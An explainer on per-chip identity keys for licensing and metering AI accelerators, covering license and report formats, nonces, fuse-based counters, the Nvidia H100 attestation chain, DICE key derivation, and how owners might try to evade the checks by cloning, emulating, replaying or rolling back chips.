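# Per-chip identity keys for AI compute licensing: making, certifying and checking them against clones and emulators

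## What a chip's identity key must prove

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill AI data centers. The United States already restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, and researchers have proposed a finer control in which each chip would count its own work and stop or slow down after using up an amount that an outside body had approved. Such a licensing scheme has to tell one chip from another over a network, even when the owner does not want it to. The usual proposal is to give each chip an identity key, a unique secret it can use to prove which chip it is. No public record shows anyone running one of these schemes on AI accelerators, so the evidence about how well one would work comes from the identity keys already inside data-center GPUs, from designs and prototypes,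 and from older systems that relied on keys in devices.

### Metering and licensing

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) proposed a security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would block the chip from working without an up-to-date license issued to that specific chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. This license is a signed digital message, unrelated to an export license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a meter, a license and a throttling action. The meter might measure clock cycles, multiplications, bytes moved to memory or energy drawn. The license sets a limit on the metered quantity, and when the chip reaches that limit it shuts down or drops to a reduced speed.

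*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stores an allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A valid license adds to the allowance, each authorized operation subtracts one, and the essential circuits halt when it reaches zero. Petrie makes "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is shielded and offline in an unknown place.

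*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the job of setting compute budgets to a national regulator or a treaty body. Here, "licensing authority" means whoever signs the licenses and checks the chips' reports of what they have computed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up a license for 6 × 10^20 operations in about a week at full load, or two and a half weeks at 40 percent. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes as a main example of regulation by computing power. Reaching that threshold would use up nearly 17,000 of these licenses. To find out who is approaching it, the authority must add up reports from thousands of chips, and the total is meaningful only if each report comes from a different,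 real chip.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short number computed from a message so that nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same hash. Changing one digit of a usage report changes its hash completely. A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. For example, chip 4417 stores its private key inside the silicon, and the authority keeps the matching public key in a registry.

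With its private key, the chip can compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message's hash. Anyone with the public key can check it. If chip 4417 signs "3 × 10^20 operations this week" and its owner changes the 3 to a 1, the check fails. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip or organization. If the manufacturer signs "this public key belongs to chip 4417", an authority that knows only the manufacturer's public key can rely on the chip's key as well. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware (low-level software that controls a device) it is running, such as "chip 4417, metering firmware with this hash".

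A chip can check a license using only the authority's public key, so it needs no secret of its own. Petrie counts it as an advantage that the main design stores nothing on the chip worth extracting. But when the authority receives a usage report over a network, it can tell the chip's report from a forgery only if the chip holds a secret. In Petrie's design, the authority signs a license for a random number that the chip's owner passes along, and it cannot tell from the number alone which chip produced it. An authority could therefore license chips that have no identity keys, but it could not meter them individually or cut off one particular chip.

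### Why a serial number is not enough

A serial number identifies a chip only to people who trust whoever reports it, because anyone who has seen the number can repeat it, print it on a sticker or program it into another device.

According to the Justice Department's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and many of them went on to China. The indictment alleges that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the replicas and their boxes. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty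 in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The most senior defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

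Labels can also hide a real chip. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) describes a complaint in a Texas case alleging that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company.

An identity key would have made the dummy servers much harder to pass off as real. An inspector could have sent each server a fresh random number and asked for a signature, which a server with no working chip could not have produced on its own. A dummy could still have passed by forwarding the number over a network to a machine with a working chip.

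### Six ways to cheat

Three of the ways to cheat need only messages. Transplanting means loading a license issued for one chip onto another, which then computes without permission. O'Gara and colleagues would block this by building an unchangeable device number into each chip and naming that number in the license. Replaying means resending an old message. A license that worked repeatedly would grant unlimited use, and an old report from a quiet week could hide a busy one. Including a value that never recurs in every message, such as a random number or a rising count, prevents this. Forging means writing a false message and passing it off as genuine. A forged report hides computation, while a forged license, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names as a key enforcement risk, permits computation the authority never approved. Signatures stop both kinds of forgery as long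 as the chip's private key, which signs reports, and the authority's private key, which signs licenses, stay secret.

A clone is a device that answers with another chip's identity key. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem for location checks, in which servers at known places time a chip's signed replies to estimate how far away it is. If the owner can read the key and load it onto another chip that runs the same protocol, the second chip can answer from where the first is supposed to be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise treat protecting the private key as the main security problem for such checks.

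An emulator is software or other hardware that imitates a chip's answers. Like a clone, it needs a copied key, unless the authority accepts keys that no manufacturer has certified. A relay passes the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and returns that chip's answer as its own, so it needs no copied key. It can make an empty box appear to be a working accelerator, or a chip in one country appear to be in another. Relaying adds a delay, which a check on response times may detect.

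### What a clone gains and what an emulator gains

Cloning and emulation both start from an extracted key, and it is tempting to treat them as one threat. They pay off differently.

An emulator with a copy of a chip's key is useful for signing false statements about what the real chip is doing. It gains little from the chip's licenses because it has almost no computing power for them to unlock. A laptop that manages 10^12 operations a second would need 19 years to work through the one-week license in the example above, and it can run without a license anyway. Suppose the owner of chip 4417 has copied its key and found a way to run the chip with its meter disabled. The emulator can then send the authority a modest usage report every week under the chip's name while the chip runs at full capacity. If the owner has instead shipped the chip abroad with its meter intact, the chip can keep using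 its licenses while an emulator near the old address answers the location checks.

A clone on a real accelerator can do actual computation. If licenses carry only a device number and a running count, two accelerators that share chip 4417's identity will both accept the same license, so they can run 1.2 × 10^21 operations when the authority authorized 6 × 10^20. Ten copies could run ten times the authorized amount while the registry lists one chip. If each license instead answers a random number from one device, the copies have to apply separately, and chip 4417 appears to use an unusually large amount of computation.

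A copied key helps in this way only if the second accelerator still enforces licenses but accepts an identity that is not its own. An owner who could switch off the license check would not need a copied key, except as cover. Cloning therefore suits accelerators that work normally but cannot get licenses under their own identities, because the chips are stolen or smuggled or because the authority has stopped renewing their licenses.

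Emulators and clones require different defenses. A heavy, timed computation can expose an emulator running on modest hardware. A clone on a real accelerator passes that test, so the authority has to catch it some other way, for instance by noticing the same identity in two places.

### What today's chips provide

Data-center GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 already have identity keys and can sign attestations, but they lack a meter that outsiders should trust. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 offers no sealed logging, and that a privileged host (the server's own system software, or whoever controls it) can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the chip. They state this as background and did not test it, but it matches other accounts. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can directly control and reset the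 performance counters on AI chips, which exist for debugging and tuning. Ansari judges reusing those counters to be the weakest of three metering designs against a determined adversary, and classifies on-chip metering as a whole as "requires R&D" because it lacks working prototypes.

This gap limits what an identity key can do on present hardware. If the host resets the counter before the chip reports, the chip will sign the false figure, and the signature will still be valid. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody can trust a cryptographic module's output when its input is corrupt, even if the module processed it correctly.

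Under a licensing scheme, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who has the chip in hand and no time limit. Existing chip security mostly protects the owner's data from outsiders. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### Requirements for a design

None of the five requirements below stops a relay, because a relay passes along a genuine answer from a genuine chip. Stopping a relay requires a separate check of how far away the chip is, or of the device in front of the inspector.

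- Unique: no two chips share a key, and each key has one entry in the registry. If a whole batch of chips held the same key, the authority could not tell their reports apart and could not cut off one without cutting off all.
- Secret: nobody can read the private key out of the chip, and that includes the owner. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security guidelines, describes keys fused in at manufacture as an accelerator's "unforgeable identity", which is true only while the key stays where the factory put it.
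- Bound to metering firmware: the chip can sign a usage report only while it runs approved firmware, and that firmware reads a meter the host cannot reset. Without this the key vouches for whatever number the host supplies.
- Fresh: every license and every report contains something that ties it to the present exchange, so that an old message fails the check.
- Revocable: the authority can declare one chip's certificate invalid and make that count, without disabling its neighbors. Short licenses help here, since a chip that gets no renewal stops when its allowance runs out. An emulator has no allowance to exhaust, so whoever receives its reports must also check that the certificate is still good.

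## Writing licenses and usage reports that fit only one chip

The authority sends licenses to the chip, which needs only a public key to check them. The chip sends back usage reports, which it has to sign with its private key. It also has to sign its license requests if the authority wants to know which chip sent them.

Licenses and usage reports also need protection against someone resending old ones. The recipient can first send a nonce, a number used only once, and accept only a reply that contains it. The chip therefore picks the nonce for a license, and the authority picks it for a report.

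### An off-switch that stores no secret

Petrie's 2025 design for an embedded off-switch deals only with licenses. It spreads thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without, such as part of an adder or a switch that routes data. Each also keeps its own allowance, which is zero at power-on, and needs its own license to add to it:

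1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and passes them to the owner, who forwards them to the authority.
2. For each nonce it approves, the authority signs a license containing that nonce.
3. The owner returns the licenses to the chip. Each block checks the signature and compares the nonce with its own.
4. If both checks pass, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and turns its logic on until the allowance runs out.

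The authority's public key is part of the chip's wiring. The alternative is to write it after manufacture into antifuses, which are write-once memory cells. Petrie prefers the wiring because somebody could write the wrong key into antifuses, by accident or on purpose. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

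The owner handles every message and can copy them all, but an old license is useless unless a block generates the same nonce again. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licenses, which corresponds to 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years. (The paper's footnote gives 1,000 blocks, which would make only 3.65 trillion.) There are 2^128 possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that a new one matches any of the 36 trillion old ones is about 10^-25. Even if all 10 billion blocks produced a new nonce every second, the first match would take about 30 million years on average.

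The chance that any two nonces match in those five years is larger, because any of the roughly n²/2 pairs among n nonces could match. The chance is about n²/(2 × 2^128), which for 36 trillion nonces is 2 × 10^-12, or one in 500 billion.

All of this assumes that the nonces are random. If tampering left only 40 of the 128 bits unpredictable, there would be about a trillion possible nonces, and an owner who had saved a million licenses could expect a match after about a million tries. Petrie therefore suggests combining several independent sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to bias all of them.

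At two licenses per block per day, the design requires the authority to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each. Data centers with no outside network connection may also object to sending out batches of random-looking numbers, since somebody could hide stolen data in them.

### What random nonces cannot tell the authority

The authority receives random numbers that a laptop could have produced. A license for a laptop's number would unlock nothing, because no block is waiting for that number, but the authority would not know this.

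Suppose a company has declared 100 accelerators, and the authority sends it enough licenses for all of them. An inspection then finds that 40 are missing. The authority wants to cut off those 40 and keep the other 60 running. With random nonces alone, it can limit the company's total to 60 chips' worth of licenses, but it can't control which chips use them. If the missing chips are running abroad, their holders can send nonces back to the company, which can divide the licenses among whichever chips it likes.

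This isn't a flaw given Petrie's goal, which was to stop unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. An authority that wants to switch off all of a company's chips doesn't need to tell them apart. But to meter chips individually, giving each its own budget, the authority in this design needs each chip to sign its nonces with its identity key.

If a chip signs requests or reports, it again has to hold a secret that its owner might extract. Petrie suggests that future blocks might attest to the computations they have allowed, building a log of the chip's activity, which would carry the same risk. A designer can limit the damage by having the blocks check licenses using only a public key, while a separate circuit signs requests and reports. An owner who copied the chip's private key could then lie about the chip's work and request licenses in its name, but could not write a license, because that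 requires the authority's private key.

### Numbered blocks and shared keys

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a single flaw would not unlock the whole chip. One kind has no random number generator, so its nonce is the block's ID followed by a count of the licenses it has used. The block writes one more antifuse for each new license, which raises the count, so the nonce never repeats. One license a day for five years takes 1,825 antifuses, and Petrie allows 2,000.

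Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable the supply. The count would then not change, and the old license would work again. To prevent this, the block can check that the antifuse has changed before adding to the allowance.

Numbered nonces partly solve the problem of the 40 missing chips. A license for a block on chip 4417 works on no other block, so if nobody can change the IDs, the authority can cap each chip's licenses or cut the chip off, even when requests are unsigned. It still cannot tell who sent a request, so a stranger could use up chip 4417's budget by sending requests in its name. The count is also predictable, so an owner can request licenses for the next 50 values and save them. A random nonce does not exist until the block generates it, which makes stockpiling licenses much harder.

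Another kind of block shares a 256-bit secret key with the authority. The authority uses the key to compute an answer to the block's random nonce, and the block repeats the calculation and compares the results. Petrie includes this variant because quantum computers may one day break the public-key signatures in common use. The same key can both check and make licenses, so an owner who extracts it can license that block forever. Giving every block a different key limits the loss to one block, but the authority then has to keep a copy of every key, which takes only 320 gigabytes for 10 billion blocks. A thief who stole that file could license every block, whereas a stolen list of public keys wouldn't help anyone forge a license.

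Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into it and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce selects 50 bits, and a valid license must contain them. The owner sees every license, so 100 licenses over five years reveal up to 5,000 bits, half the secret. By then the owner knows about 25 of any 50 bits and must guess the rest, which takes up to 2^25 tries, or about a year at one try per second. The secret lasts that long only if the authority issues licenses monthly instead of daily.

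### A version for chips already sold

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme that manufacturers could install on existing accelerators as a firmware update, whereas security blocks have to be part of a chip from the start. Each license contains an allowance in clock cycles, the chip's ID, a license number and the authority's signature. The paper's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

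The firmware checks the signature, the chip ID and that the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for instance). It accepts the license only if the license number is higher than that of any license the chip has already used. It then records the license number, adds the allowance and lets the chip work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops and checks for another license. As in the 2025 design, turning off the power forfeits any unused allowance.

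Because the chip does not have to send anything first, an owner can email a list of chip IDs to the authority, receive a batch of licenses and carry them to machines with no network connection. But the chip must keep a record of which licenses it has used, and the owner must be unable to change that record. Anyone who gets altered firmware to run defeats the whole scheme. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could work, but expects them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

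The paper estimates three months' work for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. It relies on an Nvidia product brief, which states that the H100 checks its firmware before starting and blocks older versions. Petrie infers that the chip has some protected memory, but does not know how much is free.

An owner can save up licenses that arrive in advance and keep computing after the authority stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that the authority send new licenses only after it receives a statement, signed by the chip, that the old ones have been used. Even this simple design therefore needs a private key on the chip if the authority wants to know what happened to its licenses. O'Gara and colleagues instead suggest putting an expiry date in the license, which requires a clock on the chip that the owner cannot slow down or set back.

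In Petrie's fallback for chips with no protected memory to spare, the chip generates a request containing random data each time it starts, and the authority signs the request and returns it. The 2025 design builds the same exchange into hardware.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold licenses for individual processors, though not for AI accelerators. TechSpot reports that Intel unveiled the program in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon. It was later called Intel On Demand and covered fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. These came with some circuits locked, including ones that speed up compression, encryption and database work. According to Intel, customers could pay once to activate a feature or pay based on use.

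Each processor has a Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), which the owner's software can read. Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) tells customers to enter this number on a website, along with the server's serial number and a code that proves purchase. The website generates an activation key for that one processor. Installing a key made for a different processor, or one that the processor already has, produces an error message. Customers with several keys must install them in the order they received them.

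In the format Intel (2022) published, a license contains a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit license ID, the processor's ID number (PPIN) and a list of features. The processor keeps a separate count of licenses that only goes up. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the processor first stores a certificate for the signing key, then uses it to validate the license, and turns the feature on fully after a cold restart. The PPIN is not secret. A license is tied to one processor because the owner cannot change the PPIN in a signed license, and this works as long as the owner also cannot change the PPIN in the processor.

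Intel metered paying customers by time rather than computation. The processor keeps one counter for how long it has been powered up and one for each metered feature's time in use, by default in seconds. It puts these counters and its PPIN into a "meter certificate" that software can read. The certificate's "signature" field holds only the letters MTDB, which mark the type of data. For cryptographic proof, the processor can separately sign a hash of the memory that holds the certificate. Without that signed hash, anyone who reads the certificate has to trust the software that delivered it.

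Customers could also move features to a replacement processor. In Lenovo's instructions, the customer enters the old and new PPINs and downloads a new key, and sending back a report of the processor's licenses is optional. A company selling compression features can tolerate a few duplicate licenses. A licensing authority would need signed evidence that the old chip no longer had the license, which a chip that has stopped working cannot provide.

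Intel appears to have ended the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have it, and gives its unpopularity as the likely reason. Buyers disliked paying again for circuits already in the chips they owned.

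Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can build per-chip licensing and usage metering into a mainstream server processor. It is weak evidence that such licensing would withstand a determined owner, because unlocking a compression circuit is worth far less to an attacker than removing the limits on an AI accelerator.

### Counters that survive a power cut

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design do not keep their allowance when the power goes off, so the owner loses any unused allowance and an attacker has no saved allowance to restore. For usage reports, however, the chip's running total must survive a restart. If it went back to zero, an owner could run the chip at full speed for a week, restart it and have it sign a report of almost no work.

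The total therefore has to be in memory that survives a power cut. Flash memory does, but it is often a separate part that the owner can rewrite. Having the chip sign the stored total prevents editing, but it doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which the owner copies the memory's contents on Monday, computes until Friday and then writes Monday's contents back. The check passes because the chip did sign Monday's total. Petrie describes this attack for license records, where restoring an old copy makes a used license look new.

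The usual defense is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making one from fuses, which are write-once cells like antifuses, and burning a fuse for each step. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. That is far too few to count hours, since five years contain about 43,800. But a chip that uses one license every 12 days uses only about 152 in five years, so it may have enough fuses to burn one per license.

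Between fuse burns, the chip can keep a more exact total in flash and store the number of burned fuses beside it. If the owner restores a total from an earlier license, the stored fuse count is too low and the chip rejects the record. The owner could still hide up to one license's worth of work by restoring an earlier total from the same license. To prevent this, the firmware can treat the current license as fully used after any loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues mention a similar rule, in which the chip rounds its count up at every start.

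Under this rule, an honest owner loses allowance whenever a machine crashes. If the power fails on the first day of a 12-day license, the owner loses 11 days, and the report overstates the chip's work by the same amount. Smaller licenses reduce the loss but burn more fuses, and daily ones would need 1,825 over five years. O'Gara and colleagues also consider a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the exact total as the power fails. This would prevent the loss, but it is safe only if the total is saved in memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

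### The fields of a license and a report

Petrie's 2024 license has a chip ID and a license number, and the 2025 version has a nonce. A scheme that meters each chip can use all three. Neither paper specifies a format for usage reports, but the uses discussed so far suggest what a report should contain. The examples below count in units of 10^15 operations because a 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow after about five hours on a chip doing 10^15 a second.

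| Field in the license | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | License | Passing off another kind of signed message as a license |
| Chip ID | 4417 | Using the license on another chip |
| The chip's nonce | 26904 | Replaying an old license or saving one for later |
| License number | 41 | Reusing a license if a nonce ever repeats |
| Allowance and unit | 1,000,000 units of 10^15 operations | Reading a small allowance as a large one |
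| Authority's signature | | Forging or editing a license |

| Field in the report | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | Report | Passing off another kind of signed message as a report |
| Chip ID | 4417 | Presenting one chip's report as another's |
| The authority's nonce | 83105 | Resending a report from a quiet week |
| Lifetime total | 40,362,880 units | Hiding work by "losing" a report |
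| Number of the latest license used | 41 | Saving up licenses unnoticed |
| Hash of the firmware | | Reporting from altered or outdated firmware |
| Chip's signature | | Forging or editing a report |

The message type matters because a chip signs nonces that other people choose. If the chip signed a nonce without labeling it, an owner could submit the text of a false report as the nonce and get a valid signature on it. A fixed type label at the start of every message prevents a signed answer to a challenge from passing as a report.

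A lifetime total is safer than a weekly figure because, if the report for a busy week goes missing, the next total still includes that week's work. A license request can contain the same fields as a report, plus the chip's own nonce, so one signed message can serve as both.

### One license from request to report

Suppose chip 4417 is an H100, which peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second. It has used up 40 licenses of 10^21 operations each, so its lifetime total is 40,000,000 units. The authority sends it the nonce 83104. (Real nonces would have up to 39 digits.) The chip generates its own nonce, 26904, and signs a request that contains both nonces, its ID, its lifetime total and the hash of its firmware.

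The authority looks up chip 4417's public key and checks the signature. It also confirms that the request contains 83104, that the firmware is an approved version, and that the total is no lower than last time. Then it signs license 41, which allows chip 4417 another 10^21 operations and contains the nonce 26904. The chip checks the license, burns a fuse, confirms that the fuse has burned, and adds 1,000,000 units to its allowance. The added units would last a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of full speed.

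The owner copies the license to chip 4418. The signature is valid because the authority signed this license, but the ID and nonce don't match those required by chip 4418. If the owner changes the ID to 4418, the signature no longer matches.

Next the owner loads the license into chip 4417 a second time. The chip has discarded nonce 26904 and has already recorded license 41, so it rejects the license. Restarting the chip does not help, because the allowance goes back to zero and the burned fuse still shows that the chip has used license 41.

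After a week at 60 percent of full speed, the chip has done 362,880 units of work. The authority sends the nonce 83105, and the chip signs a report containing that nonce and its lifetime total of 40,362,880 units. If the owner lowers the total, the signature will not verify. If the owner resends the previous report, the authority can tell it is old because it contains the nonce 83104.

The owner could also try to hide work with a rollback before the report is due, by turning the chip off and restoring a copy of the flash memory from before license 41. That record matches 40 burned fuses, but the chip now has 41, so the firmware rejects it. A copy from the first day of license 41 would match the fuse count, but under the cautious rule the chip counts the whole license as used after losing power. It therefore reports 41,000,000 units and needs a new license before it can continue. The owner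 loses 637,120 units of allowance, about a week's work at full speed, and the report overstates the chip's work.

If the owner extracts chip 4417's private key and loads it into a second accelerator along with the ID 4417, the second accelerator can generate its own nonce and sign its own request with a valid signature. If the owner has also matched the total and the count of used licenses, every other field is valid too, so the authority sends a license and the second accelerator starts computing. The two chips' totals may later conflict, which could reveal the copy, but the message format would not have stopped it from getting that first license.

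## Storing a secret in fuses and deriving signing keys from it

Chip 4417 needs a private key that survives power cuts, stays the same for years and never leaves the silicon. Chipmakers usually burn the key into fuses, or burn in a random secret from which the chip computes the key each time it starts.

### How fuses hold bits

An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a narrow conducting strip. To write a 1, a programming circuit drives a large current through the strip for a few microseconds. The current moves atoms along the strip until it thins or breaks, which raises its resistance many times over. An antifuse starts as a layer of insulating oxide a few nanometers thick. A voltage well above the chip's normal supply creates a permanent conducting path through the oxide. The chip reads either type by passing a small current through it and comparing the result with a reference.

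The chip cannot put the atoms back or repair the oxide, so a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. For example, 4417 is 1000101000001 in binary. An owner who could burn one more fuse could change this to 1000101000011, which is 4419, but could never produce 4418, because that requires clearing the last bit. To guard against such changes, designers can burn a lock fuse that disables further writing. They can also store each bit next to its opposite, so that any added 1 creates an illegal pair.

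None of this stops anyone from reading the secret. When the power comes on, a controller copies the fuse values into registers, and the chip's wiring determines which circuits can read those registers. Ideally the wiring lets only one small security circuit read the secret and gives the computing cores, the host's software and the debugging port no path to it. An attacker can get around the wiring by opening the package and examining the fuses directly, but this takes skill and expensive equipment.

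### The identity chain in an Nvidia H100

The H100's confidential computing mode encrypts a customer's data on its way to and from the GPU so that whoever runs the server can't read it. Customers need to know that they are connected to a real H100, so each chip has an identity. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing.

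*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the chip uses this Device Identity Key. The key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports. According to the paper, the GPU computes the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of specific firmware. Nertney adds that the chip regenerates the attestation key by the same calculation at every full reset.

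Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Whose key it vouches for | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's attestation key | The chip, with its identity key | GPU |
| Device Identity | The chip's identity key | Nvidia's provisioner key | GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's provisioner key | Nvidia's model key | Driver |
| Model | Nvidia's model key | Nvidia's root key | Driver |
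| Root | Nvidia's root key | Itself | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The public half of the identity key doesn't need to be stored in fuses. According to the slides *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the driver builds the device certificate from a public key in the GPU's EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip. Replacing that key would only invalidate the certificate, because Nvidia's signature would no longer match.

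The check of an H100 has five steps:

1. The verifier, a program acting for the customer, generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits.
2. It collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks each signature in the chain and asks Nvidia's online status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
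4. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them. If any hash differs, the GPU fails.

A licensing authority could run the same check with its own nonces. Nertney warns that a customer who verifies a GPU on a disconnected network may be using an outdated list of revoked certificates. This would be less of a problem for an authority, because it would check the reports at its own office, which can stay online even if the data center does not.

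Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the H100's confidential mode disables all the GPU's performance counters, since an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A development mode turns the counters back on but removes the confidential protections. The chip's attestation report shows which mode it is in, so an authority could reject reports from the wrong mode, but it could not use those counters for metering while the protections were on. A metered accelerator would need a separate counter that runs in the protected mode and reveals only a coarse total.

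### What Gu and colleagues saw and what they inferred

The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with eight H100s and assigned one at a time to a protected virtual machine. They intercepted functions in Nvidia's driver and verification tools to extract the certificates and attestation reports, so they saw the five certificates and 64 records directly. They also watched the driver supply firmware images and start the GPU's processors.

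They could not see inside the GPU, where the fuses are, so for that part they relied on Nvidia's patents, papers and talks. These sources disagree about which processor handles attestation. The patents describe a security processor called SEC2 that produces the attestation report, and Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can read the identity key. In the 2023 talk, a different processor, the Foundation Security Processor, handles attestation, and the slides show it beside a box labeled "IK Fuses".

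Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security, because both processors are in the part of the chip that customers already have to trust. That is reasonable for confidential computing, but a licensing authority would have more reason to care. The chip's owner would look for flaws in the firmware of any processor that can read the key, so the authority would need to know which firmware to examine.

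Their account of the attestation key also changed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the study, that the GPU measures certain security fuses and derives the key from those measurements. In the 2026 version, they wrote that the GPU derives it from a fused secret combined with firmware measurements, which would give altered firmware a different key. If the key depended only on fuses, altered firmware could sign with the same key as before, and the authority would have to detect the change from the hashes in the report. They did not observe the calculation itself in either version, so it remains uncertain how tightly the H100 binds its key to its firmware.

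### Giving each version of the firmware its own key

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a general method for binding keys to firmware, published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. A chip starts up in stages, and each stage loads the next. With DICE, each stage also computes a secret for the next stage from its own secret and a hash of the next stage's code.

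The mixing function is usually HMAC, a hash that takes a secret as well as a message. Nobody can feasibly predict its output without the secret, or work back from the output to the secret. Suppose a chip has permanent boot code, a loader and metering firmware. If S₀ is the fused secret, the chip computes:

- S₁ = HMAC(S₀, hash of the loader)
- S₂ = HMAC(S₁, hash of the metering firmware)

At each stage, the chip also uses the new secret to generate a key pair. The same secret always gives the same pair.

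When the power comes on, the boot code hashes the loader and computes S₁ and the loader's key pair. It signs a certificate for the loader's public key that includes the loader's hash. Then it makes S₀ inaccessible until the next restart and starts the loader. The loader does the same for the metering firmware, which receives S₂ and a certificate but not S₁.

The example below replaces HMAC with a toy function that adds the secret to the hash, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits. This function would be useless for security because anyone could try all 10,000 secrets. For chip 4417 with approved firmware, 4821 + 3307 = 8128, whose square is 66,064,384, so S₁ is 4384. Then 4384 + 1957 = 6341, whose square is 40,208,281, so S₂ is 8281.

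| Chip and firmware | S₀ | Loader's hash | S₁ | Metering firmware's hash | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417, all approved | 4821 | 3307 | 4384 | 1957 | 8281 |
| 4417, altered metering firmware | 4821 | 3307 | 4384 | 7140 | 2576 |
| 4417, altered loader | 4821 | 5518 | 4921 | 1957 | 6884 |
| 4418, all approved | 9064 | 3307 | 1641 | 1957 | 5604 |

The altered metering firmware receives 2576 and can't compute 8281 from it. Whoever altered it may know that the approved version's hash is 1957, but would also need S₁, which the loader doesn't pass to the firmware. Altering the loader doesn't help, because the boot code then gives it 4921 instead of 4384. In the last row, a different chip gets different keys even from identical firmware.

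### A false report from altered firmware

Suppose the owner of chip 4417 changes its metering firmware to report half the chip's work. The first obstacle is secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The owner might get past this by finding a flaw in the check or stealing the manufacturer's signing key. The altered firmware then runs, but its private key comes from 2576.

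The firmware can write anything in the report, including the hash of the approved version, but the signature fails when the authority checks it against the public key that belongs to 8281. The owner could also send the certificate for the new key, but the loader wrote the hash 7140 in that certificate, and 7140 is not on the authority's list of approved firmware. The certificate is therefore better evidence than the firmware hash in the report, which the metering firmware fills in.

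The same check catches an owner who goes back to an old version with a known flaw. The old version has a genuine manufacturer's signature, but its hash is different, so its key is different too.

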